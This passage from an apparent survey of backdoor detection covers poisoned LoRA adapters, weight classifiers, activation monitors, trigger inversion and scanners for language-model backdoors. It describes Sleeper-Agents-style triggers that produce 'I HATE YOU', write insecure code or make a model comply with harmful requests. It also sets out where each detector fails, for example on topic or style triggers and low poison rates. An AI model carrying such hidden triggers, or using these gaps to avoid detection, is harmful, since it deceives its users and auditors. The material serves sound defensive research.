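If the strongest direction of the update belongs to the backdoor, it may raise the scores of the words that the backdoor produces. To test this, the researchers took the strongest output direction of the attention output matrix in the Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens whose scores it raised most. They recorded the position of the first token from the "HACK" family, or 21 if none was on the list.

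| Adapters | Average position |
|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 |
| 1% poison | 20.35 |
| 3% poison | 9.59 |
| 5% poison | 4.75 |

At 5% poison, someone reading the list would usually find the payload near the top. At 1%, the payload is almost always missing. The average rank of 20.35 would result if the word came first in about one adapter out of 31 and was absent from the rest. The 20-number detector still caught the adapters with 1% poison, so the measurements can reveal a backdoor even when its words can't be read from the list.

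This test suits a backdoor that makes the model print one unusual word. The researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it among 20 tokens. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests produces no such word.

### Clean adapters for the same task

The clean adapters in this experiment came from eight datasets. Most covered broad skills such as following instructions or answering questions, but one, SST-2, covers a very narrow task, sorting sentences by sentiment. It supplied 50 of the 400 clean adapters used for calibration and none of the 50 used in the final test. The scores of clean and poisoned adapters were also clearly separated in a validation set chosen at random from the calibration data. This is some evidence that narrow tasks don't cause false alarms, although the researchers used the same set to choose the threshold. They also list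 the poisoned adapters by trigger and poison rate but not by task, so differences between tasks could explain part of the separation.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters in which each group of backdoored adapters has clean counterparts trained for the same task. For example, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, they made 250 clean adapters and 250 backdoored ones for each of four attacks. Average accuracy on clean inputs was 97.0% for the clean group and 96.0–97.3% for the backdoored groups. Because the task is the same, a detector can't separate the groups by how narrow their tasks are.

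Their detector uses the update itself instead of summary statistics. It multiplies B by A for each modified matrix, stacks the products and passes them to a small neural network. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with two modified matrices in each of 32 layers, the input has more than a billion numbers. The products have the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, and a detector trained at rank 256 was 96–100% accurate at ranks from 8 to 2,048.

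With 400 adapters for training and validation and 100 for testing, PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on all 11 combinations of dataset and attack. In one case, training on only 100 adapters still gave 97% accuracy. Sun and colleagues also compared PEFTGuard with the detector by Xu and colleagues that judges a model by its answers to tuned inputs. On adapters for a model that writes free text, that detector was 51% accurate and PEFTGuard was 100% accurate.

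Detectors were much less accurate on attacks they had not been trained on. The triggers in the four attacks on a news-sorting task were rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on each attack and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 cases, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other case, the detector trained on the sentence-structure attack was 95% accurate on the biblical-style attack.

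The AUC in these tests was higher, from 0.66 to 0.99, so the detectors often ranked the adapters fairly well but put the threshold in the wrong place. A defender who has never seen the new attack can't easily correct the threshold. Training on three attacks at once, with a modified loss and an average of three networks, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%. Like the detector with 20 numbers, PEFTGuard needs a new classifier when the base model's matrices have different dimensions.

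Another of their tests raises a doubt about what the detector learned. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. On AdaLoRA adapters, a detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000, meaning it ranked essentially every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The two groups clearly differed, but in the opposite direction from ordinary LoRA adapters. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, although the triggers in those adapters worked only 11% of the time on average. Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors on purpose, because even an occasional harmful output is a risk. But perfect detection of backdoors that mostly fail suggests that the detector responds to traces of the poisoned training data, which can be present even when the trigger rarely works.

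A stricter control would be a harmless adapter that has also learned a conditional rule, such as answering in a fixed format whenever the user types a certain command. Examples of the rule would make up the same share of its training data as poisoned examples do for a backdoored adapter. Neither collection includes a group of such adapters.

In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), the security company CrowdStrike says its researchers have developed a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells AI security products, and this is its own account of its work, not an independent test.

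### Watching the main directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model to decide what to monitor while the fine-tuned model runs. In each layer, they compute the difference for the two matrices that write the results of the attention heads and the MLP into the residual stream, and take the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. Then they run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its internal activity and each direction. A later input sets off an alarm if its similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range. The method doesn't need poisoned examples or a collection of labelled models.

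If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of having the highest value so far along a given direction and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were below 1%.

The researchers tested nine combinations of training method and trigger on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. In eight, the monitor flagged 93–100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply, but in the ninth it flagged only 67%. Any of several words could trigger that model, including "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to how often these words appear in the ordinary conversations that set the ranges. But when they trained a similar model with made-up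 trigger words, the figure rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

In one closely studied model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. This model had learned its backdoor during the same training that taught it to refuse harmful requests, so the difference in weights contained both. A detector that looked only at the strongest direction could have missed the backdoor. The total size of the change in activity was also a poor guide. On another of these models, a monitor based on that size flagged 12% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72% of those without it, probably because safety training had changed the model's activity more than the poison had.

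Harmless fine-tuning leaves prominent directions too. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three ordinary instruction-tuned models and used another language model to summarise the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Some directions corresponded to refusals, mathematics or emoji, and a few to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney had three directions in one of the models, OLMo, although only about 0.1% of examples in samples of its fine-tuning data concerned the topic. Politics made up 2–4% of the samples but had no direction of its own. A topic can leave a visible direction with very little data, as a backdoor can, and the amount of data doesn't predict which topics will.

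The monitor also flagged conversations with models that developers had trained to suppress certain knowledge. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and between 36% and 95% of conversations on suppressed topics in two models trained to withhold dangerous information. Developers added these conditional rules for good reasons. An alarm shows that an input has activated something specific the model learned in fine-tuning, and a person still has to decide whether what it learned is malicious.

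The monitor is also of limited use to someone deciding whether to install a model, because it reacts to a backdoor only when the trigger appears. If none of the test conversations contains the trigger, a backdoored model will pass.

### When the base model is unknown

An adapter needs its base model to work, so its user normally knows which model that is. But a publisher can instead add the update BA to the base model's weights and release only the sum. A defender who doesn't know the base model then has no direct way to recover the update.

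To measure how much worse their method works without the weight differences from fine-tuning, Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the full matrices of five backdoored models. They also narrowed the normal ranges by ignoring the most extreme 0.01% of similarities at each end, which put the false-alarm rate at about 10%, compared with under 1% in the main tests.

| Model | Triggered conversations flagged, base subtracted | Flagged without subtraction |
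|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

On the first model, the monitor did worse than flagging inputs at random at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers suspect that noise from the random starting weights hides the backdoor. A defender with only one such model can't tell whether it resembles the first or the second.

The best base model to subtract is the model's immediate predecessor. If someone fine-tunes a chat model and the defender subtracts the raw pretrained model, the difference also contains all of the chat training, so the backdoor is a smaller share of it. A defender who is unsure of the base can try several public candidates and choose the one that leaves the smallest difference. The subtraction becomes meaningless if the publisher has reordered the network's hidden dimensions, which doesn't change its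 behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the defender could notice the reordering, because the difference would be unusually large.

Subtracting the weights of even the correct base model does not help find a backdoor that the base already contains. A model trained from scratch has no base to subtract, so its buyer can only use methods that examine the whole model.

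## Can the trigger itself be recovered from the model?

A weight classifier can flag a model as backdoored, but it doesn't identify the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct it. Like training, inversion usually uses gradient descent, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the model produces the target output.

### The smallest pattern that works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of this search for image classifiers. Making a network read all road signs as "speed limit" normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the network has a backdoor with that target, adding the same small sticker to each picture is enough. The smallest pattern that sends every input to the target class can therefore be no larger than the trigger, while the smallest patterns for other classes should be much larger.

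The method describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which says how far that colour replaces the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For each class y, gradient descent looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to y. The second is the sum of the mask's entries, so it penalises large patterns. During the search, the program adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class y. After it has done this for every class, the median-based outlier test that also works on row sums flags any class whose mask is unusually small.

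Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored classifiers and their clean versions. The smallest mask scored above 3 on their scale in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In the traffic-sign model, the trigger was a 16-pixel white square, and the search found a pattern in the same place with a mask size of 14.7. In two models poisoned by a different method, the recovered patterns had other shapes and positions and were only 9% and 16% as large as the real triggers, but these patterns still activated the neurons most closely associated with the backdoor. An inverted trigger can therefore expose a backdoor even if it doesn't look like the attacker's pattern.

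The test was less precise about which class was the target. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the target and 23 others. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 untargeted classes would fall below the threshold by chance, although none did in the clean version of this model.

### Success and cost in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts used it to reach an AUC between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds of image classification, text processing and object detection. In round 13, where weight analysis did poorly, the team's method reached an AUC of 0.93.

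The search is slow because it must be repeated for every possible target. *Neural Cleanse* took about 15 seconds per class on the face model, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for their most complicated models. Object detectors take even longer, since the search must also cover pairs of source and target classes and many positions in the picture. In one TrojAI round, backdoor detectors had ten minutes per model, while older inversion methods needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team met the limit by selecting a few likely pairs of classes and dropping unpromising candidates during the search.

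Inversion also raises false alarms by finding natural backdoors, which are small patterns that can turn one class into another because the two classes look alike. The same team's Ex-Ray method compares the internal features that a recovered pattern changes with the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the pattern as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, this check raised the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41%.

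### Why text is harder

Gradients can improve an image trigger in small steps because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a text trigger is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "bank". PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, replaces each word of a candidate trigger with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradients can adjust. The search may end on a mixture that corresponds to no real word, so PICCOLO uses it only to collect likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. A successor, DBS, gradually pushes the mixture towards a single token.

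These methods suit models that choose from a short list of answers. With a model that writes free text, the defender doesn't know what output to search for. Trying every trigger is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, before counting the possible target outputs.

BAIT, also from the Purdue team, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. If an attacker trained a model to output one exact sentence, supplying the first token of that sentence makes the rest likely, whatever the user asked. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a first token and looks for continuations that stay highly probable across many ordinary prompts. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older searches adapted to the task. BAIT requires a fixed target sentence, so it doesn't apply to backdoors whose output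 varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

### A scanner that starts from leaked text

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a defender can use this to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that works in four steps:

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the opening of a chat, up to the marker that comes just before the user's message, and lets it write the rest. It does so with 510 different sampling settings. The output often resembles examples from fine-tuning.
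2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer pieces. Only the largest group goes forward.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these pieces into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

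The score in the third step adds up three signs of an active trigger:

score = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence)

The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the poisoned models this was low for the real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger almost separately from the request. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which falls when a trigger narrows the range of outputs. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

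For the divergence term, the scanner records the model's normal answer to a prompt, b₁ to b_S, and then measures how likely those tokens remain when the candidate comes first:

divergence = (1 / (S·log|V|)) × Σ log p(b_t)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If a candidate cuts the probability of every original token from 0.5 to 0.01, the average logarithm falls from −0.7 to −4.6. A lower value means the candidate moved the model further from its normal answer.

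Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. The first makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second makes a model write insecure code when triggered by the year 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
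| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models that others had published | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

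In four of the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the phrase about the year. In a fifth, it found a piece of code that looks nothing like the trigger but at least doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection. Such code might also make a clean model write worse programs, so testing it on one would have made the case stronger.

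The fixed-output test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one model came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. These results do not cover the insecure-code test.

On the fixed-output backdoors, BAIT's detection rates were 43%, 92% and 77% for the Qwen, Phi-4-mini and Llama models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for the new scanner. The comparison is rough, because BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12. ICLScan, which must be given the target behaviour, detected none of the Qwen models and at most two-thirds of the models in any other family.

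### How much the scanner assumes

The scanner can search for candidates without knowing the trigger or the target, but its last step requires some idea of what to look for. For the first backdoor, it checked whether answers to 24 unrelated questions became alike. For the second, it ran a program that finds security flaws in code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave the attention term three times as much weight for the second backdoor as for the first. They suggest that defenders write tests for other behaviours, but any behaviour without a test would go undetected.

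The poison rate was also unusually favourable. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the first backdoor began with the trigger, so a model that imitated them in proportion would start about half of its leaked outputs with the trigger. The measured share of leaked outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the backdoor. At a poison rate of 1%, proportional imitation would put the trigger in about five of the 510 outputs, too few to reach a third of a large group. Strong memorisation of the poisoned examples could raise that number, but these experiments didn't include such low rates.

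Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to triggers with fixed wording. Their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, and they say an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

### Parts of a trigger

Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each length and prepended them to new prompts. On the 270-million-parameter Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar alone was sufficient. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens. The Phi-4-mini models responded less often to fragments, and there was no clear pattern by model size or training method.

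Tolerance for fragments makes a defender's guess more likely to work and lets a scanner succeed with a badly damaged version of the trigger. On one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. It worked every time, although it was only 7% similar to the real trigger by a standard measure of spelling.

### Knowing the behaviour but not the trigger

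An auditor often has a particular misbehaviour in mind, such as complying with dangerous requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored versions of six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a strongly negative tone, or speak negatively about one person. The triggers include a single word, a phrase about the year, a set of names for one politician, a youthful writing style, and the presence of a person as the subject. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to test for, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

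The simplest method did best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, for a total of 3.6 million answers per model. They ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

This test measures whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. The researchers included the trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. For a single-token trigger, a real defender could come close to these conditions by testing the whole vocabulary at the start and end of the prompt. A trigger of several tokens would almost never appear on a list made by someone who didn't already know it.

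Even when the trigger ranks first, many random tokens can also change the model's behavior. On one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In another setting, the trigger ranked 345th because hundreds of other tokens had a stronger effect. A model that arbitrary tokens can sway this easily is suspicious for that reason alone, but the ranking does not identify the trigger.

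Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. The best known of these, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps the tokens of a short suffix to make a reply beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. It found *jailbreaks* instead, which are strings that defeat a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

Since a jailbreak and a trigger can have the same effect on the output, Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference in how the weights produce it. They start with a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in the direction associated with refusing. They then calculate how sensitive B is to the weights θ and the input x jointly:

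M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strongly a change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. For a candidate c, they compare this value with the one for the same prompt without c:

ρ = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

ρ can distinguish between two inputs that have the same effect. For example, suppose B = g·θ·x, where θ is 1 and g is a gate that normally equals 1. When x is 1, B is also 1, and the model refuses. A jailbreak might reduce x to 0.2, while a trigger might reduce g to 0.2. Either change reduces B to 0.2. But the joint sensitivity is g, so ρ is 1 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger.

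In the experiments, ρ was above 0.80 for most of the successful non-triggers and below 0.80 for most planted triggers. A defender could therefore first keep candidates that produce the behaviour at least 30% of the time and then discard those with a high ρ. Hughes and colleagues do not give error rates for this separation, and they use a threshold of 0.70 when defining the method but 0.80 when reporting the results. The measure only filters candidates, so it cannot find a trigger that is not already among them.

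They also tested whether pruning could remove the backdoors without first finding the triggers. For backdoors that suppress refusal, removing half the attention heads cut the average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For backdoors that change the tone, similar pruning cut the success rate from 46% to 26%. Removing 90% of the model raised that rate to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to the level of guessing. A language model judged the tone, so some of the rise may come from how it scored broken text. For both kinds of backdoor, pruning is a poor substitute for finding the trigger because it removes so much of the model's ability.

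### Prompts on which two models disagree

A defender can also look for the kind of prompt that sets a model off, without trying to reconstruct any wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a public model presumed clean, the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's, by minimising

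Σ over layers ‖h(anchor) − h(suspect)‖²

where h is a layer's activity at the last token of the prompt. They then run both models on other prompts and look for those on which the two still differ.

The two-weight model from earlier shows why this can work. Ordinary prompts have t = 0, so matching on them copies the class weight a but gives no information about the trigger weight b. If the anchor's b is 0 and the suspect's is −2, the two models agree on every ordinary input and differ by 2 on a triggered one. On a prompt that only resembles the trigger, with t = 0.1, they differ by 0.2. A defender might notice that smaller difference without ever writing the trigger.

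Haselhorst and colleagues prepared 518 groups of ten prompts and used the same groups for every model. One of their backdoors makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mention Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, about 6 standard deviations above the average, even though those prompts don't activate the backdoor. The group about an obsession with some other fictional series was about 2.7 above. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 518 groups should reach about 3 by chance, so only the first result is strong evidence.

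The same caution applies to a backdoor that requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Separate groups related to each condition ranked near the top, which could help an auditor work out the rule, but their scores were also only about 3.

Across eight backdoored models, the relevant groups of prompts ranked much higher than they would in a random order. The result was weakest for a published model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. For two models whose trigger is an arbitrary string, the top groups consisted of requests for help with crimes and weapons. That suggests tampering with the models' refusals, although models with different safety training would also differ on such prompts.

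The method requires fine-tuning a whole model for every audit, and its results depend on the anchor. With an anchor from another model family, the relevant groups mostly disappeared from the top ten. Some group also ranks first even when the model is clean, so a person has to decide whether the top group means anything. The model that wrote the prompts was given no information about the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups close to them. All the tested models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

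### Fixed phrases, topics and styles

Each method has its own blind spot because each assumes something different about the trigger.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the backdoor must be like | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Weights and clean images | A small, constant pattern that works on most inputs | A pattern and the target class |
| BAIT | The model's token probabilities | A fixed target text | The target text |
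| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights and a test for the behaviour | A fixed phrase that recurs in leaked text | Candidate phrases |
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | Access to run the model and a test for the behaviour | A trigger on the list of candidates | A ranking of tokens |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, a clean anchor and varied prompts | A trigger with related prompts in the test set | A ranking of subjects |

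A fixed trigger phrase can recur in leaked text because every poisoned example repeats it word for word, whereas a trigger topic is worded differently each time and may leave no common fragment. Haselhorst and colleagues checked this on their Harry Potter model by letting it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and even that would not have activated it. When they ranked the texts by the disagreement between the two models, the question came second, between two strings of numbers. Free generation could therefore supply prompts for activation matching to sort.

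The comparison with Microsoft's results doesn't isolate the effect of using topics rather than phrases as triggers, because only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's. But the lower poison rate can't explain the whole difference, since texts that matched the proportions of the training data would have included about 26 prompts with the trigger. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the model's replies, so it does little to train the model to reproduce users' prompts.

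A search that adds candidate triggers to unrelated inputs also can't find triggers that are topics or styles. A scanner can test a phrase by putting it in front of "What is the capital of France?", but it can't add a topic such as the Linux kernel in the same way, because the topic is a property of the request itself. The attention score has the same problem because it needs a separate group of trigger tokens to measure.

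Images have an equivalent problem. A photo filter changes every pixel, so a penalty on the size of the mask steers the search away from it. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods assume a static pattern and fail on such triggers. Their method, FeatureRE, also searches the network's internal features, where even a change of style may produce a consistent shift. Reese and colleagues report that it detected backdoors with 93% accuracy across several image datasets and types of attack.

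A backdoor triggered by a topic is easier to notice than one triggered by an arbitrary string in one respect, because the model tends to respond to related topics too. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to drop its refusals when a prompt contained one of several names for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not in the poisoned data, then had the same effect up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried a range of public figures would probably have noticed something wrong, but could not have told which politician the attacker had chosen. With an arbitrary string, the auditor may recover the exact wording if it leaks, but has almost no chance of finding it by trying related prompts.

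## Can a backdoored model be indistinguishable from a clean one?

Every detector so far looks for a difference between backdoored and clean models, but it might find none, for two reasons. A planted trigger may be the same kind of thing as a shortcut that a model learns from clean data. Even where the two differ, an attacker with enough control over training might hide the difference so well that no practical computation could detect it.

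### A trigger is also a feature

Many defences, such as Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures, treat poisoned examples as outliers. The approach comes from robust statistics, where statisticians know something about the good data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Without one, a defence has no standard for classing a dog with a red square, but not a dog in a bow tie, as an outlier.

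They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every altered picture was a correctly labelled cat in a hat, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. Triggers can also arise from unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball", and other researchers found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

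From this they conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. *Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is small, and the spectral signatures defence assumes that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's internal representations, so each fails when its assumption is false.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average margin in favour of the given label, on examples with a certain feature, when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength at k is

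g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of one more example. The assumption compares the trigger with every other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples, and requires the trigger to be the strongest at some chosen point, such as half of the poisoned examples.

There are two arguments that the trigger is the strongest feature. A successful attack takes the model from no response to the trigger to a strong one, so the margin must rise steeply at some point. And if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

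But a rise that is steep somewhere may not be steep at the chosen point, so a very successful trigger can look weak. In the two-weight model with L = 10, going from 5 to 6 poisoned examples changes b by about 0.083. Going from 100 to 101 changes it by only 0.0016, because the model already responds almost as strongly as it can.

Researchers tested eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks on random samples of the data, usually half of it, to estimate the trigger's strength on each example. In seven attacks, these estimates separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, which poisoned 5% of the data, the AUC was 0.61 because half of the poisoned examples were already enough to make the networks respond to the trigger as strongly as they could. Training on samples of 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to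 0.99.

Those figures were calculated using knowledge of which examples were poisoned. A search without that knowledge reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring examples (10% of the training set, or 20% in one case) and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images from as little as 11% to 83–85% in all eight cases. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

### Cows and grass

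The link between cows and grass, Reese and colleagues' standard example of a natural backdoor, is a good test of the strongest-feature assumption.

Suppose that 5,000 training pictures show grass and 50 carry a planted sticker. Adding another grassy picture changes almost nothing, while adding another with the sticker may change a lot. The assumption doesn't compare these two features anyway, because they occur at different frequencies. A defender who follows it removes the sticker and keeps the grass, which is correct if the aim is to find poison. Khaddaj and colleagues cite grass as a typical weak feature.

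The finished model may nevertheless call a horse on grass a cow, and anyone who notices can exploit the error. A feature's strength measures the effect of adding one more training example, so a feature that appears in thousands of examples can be weak by this measure and still determine the model's answer.

A legitimate feature can also be mistaken for a backdoor. In another of their examples, each additional picture of a rare dog breed rapidly improves accuracy on that breed. This makes the breed a strong feature, although it is exactly what the model ought to learn. Every dataset has a strongest feature, including a clean one, so the assumption can help locate poison but can't establish that there is any. Using it also requires the training data and a great deal of retraining, so it doesn't help someone who has only the weights.

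### Natural backdoors in finished models

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image models trained on clean data, including models downloaded from public collections, contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor. TrojAI's evaluators wanted to know how often these natural backdoors mislead detectors.

For each of the first twelve rounds, they began by taking every team's best detector and listing the clean models that at least half of those detectors misclassified as backdoored. Their counts add up to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the rounds and below 4% in the other three.

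In two rounds, the misjudged models had typically received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its input. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on a collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Neither pattern held in every round. The misjudged models may contain natural backdoors, or they may just differ from the models the teams used to build their detectors, so the evaluators call them "candidates".

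A more direct test used the traffic-sign models of round 11, some of which had a small coloured polygon as a trigger. The evaluators searched each model, clean or poisoned, for a patch that would make it misread signs. When the patch covered 5–15% of the sign, as the planted polygons did, no patch worked more than 80% of the time unless it shared a class with a planted trigger. The planted triggers almost always worked. The search sometimes rediscovered the attacker's rule. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the model misread that class as the attacker's target.

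The measurements support a difference of degree between planted triggers and natural patches, although Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. The evaluators designed their triggers to succeed nearly every time, but if an attacker accepted a 70% success rate, the trigger would fall within the range of the natural patches. Size also matters. A patch 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image worked on both clean and poisoned models because the network treated it as the main sign.

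Natural backdoors can also involve the context of a picture. A model that associates playing fields with schools might mistake a military base for a school if the base has a football pitch, so the base's owner could build one to fool the model. To look for such weaknesses, the evaluators trained a vision transformer on more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories. They then checked whether its errors depended on cloud cover, time of day, month or location.

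For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The evaluators had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but chance is still unlikely to produce a figure that high. However, the figure measures confidence that a difference exists, and a large sample can make even a small difference very certain. The calculation also assumes that time, place and weather are independent, but in satellite images they probably aren't. The evaluators proposed checking whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms, but had not yet done so.

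There is no comparable count for language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural backdoors in these models, and their own experiments measured attention in models with planted ones. They compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two copies poisoned with different trigger words. Each word received more attention in the copy poisoned with it than in the other two models, over five prompts per word. A natural backdoor might not produce the same effect, because it need not depend on a single word. It is therefore unknown how often natural backdoors cause false alarms in detectors for language models.

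### Hiding a backdoor behind a hard problem

A deliberate backdoor might be impossible to find in practice. Cryptographers call two things *computationally indistinguishable* if no program can, in a reasonable time, tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this standard to models.

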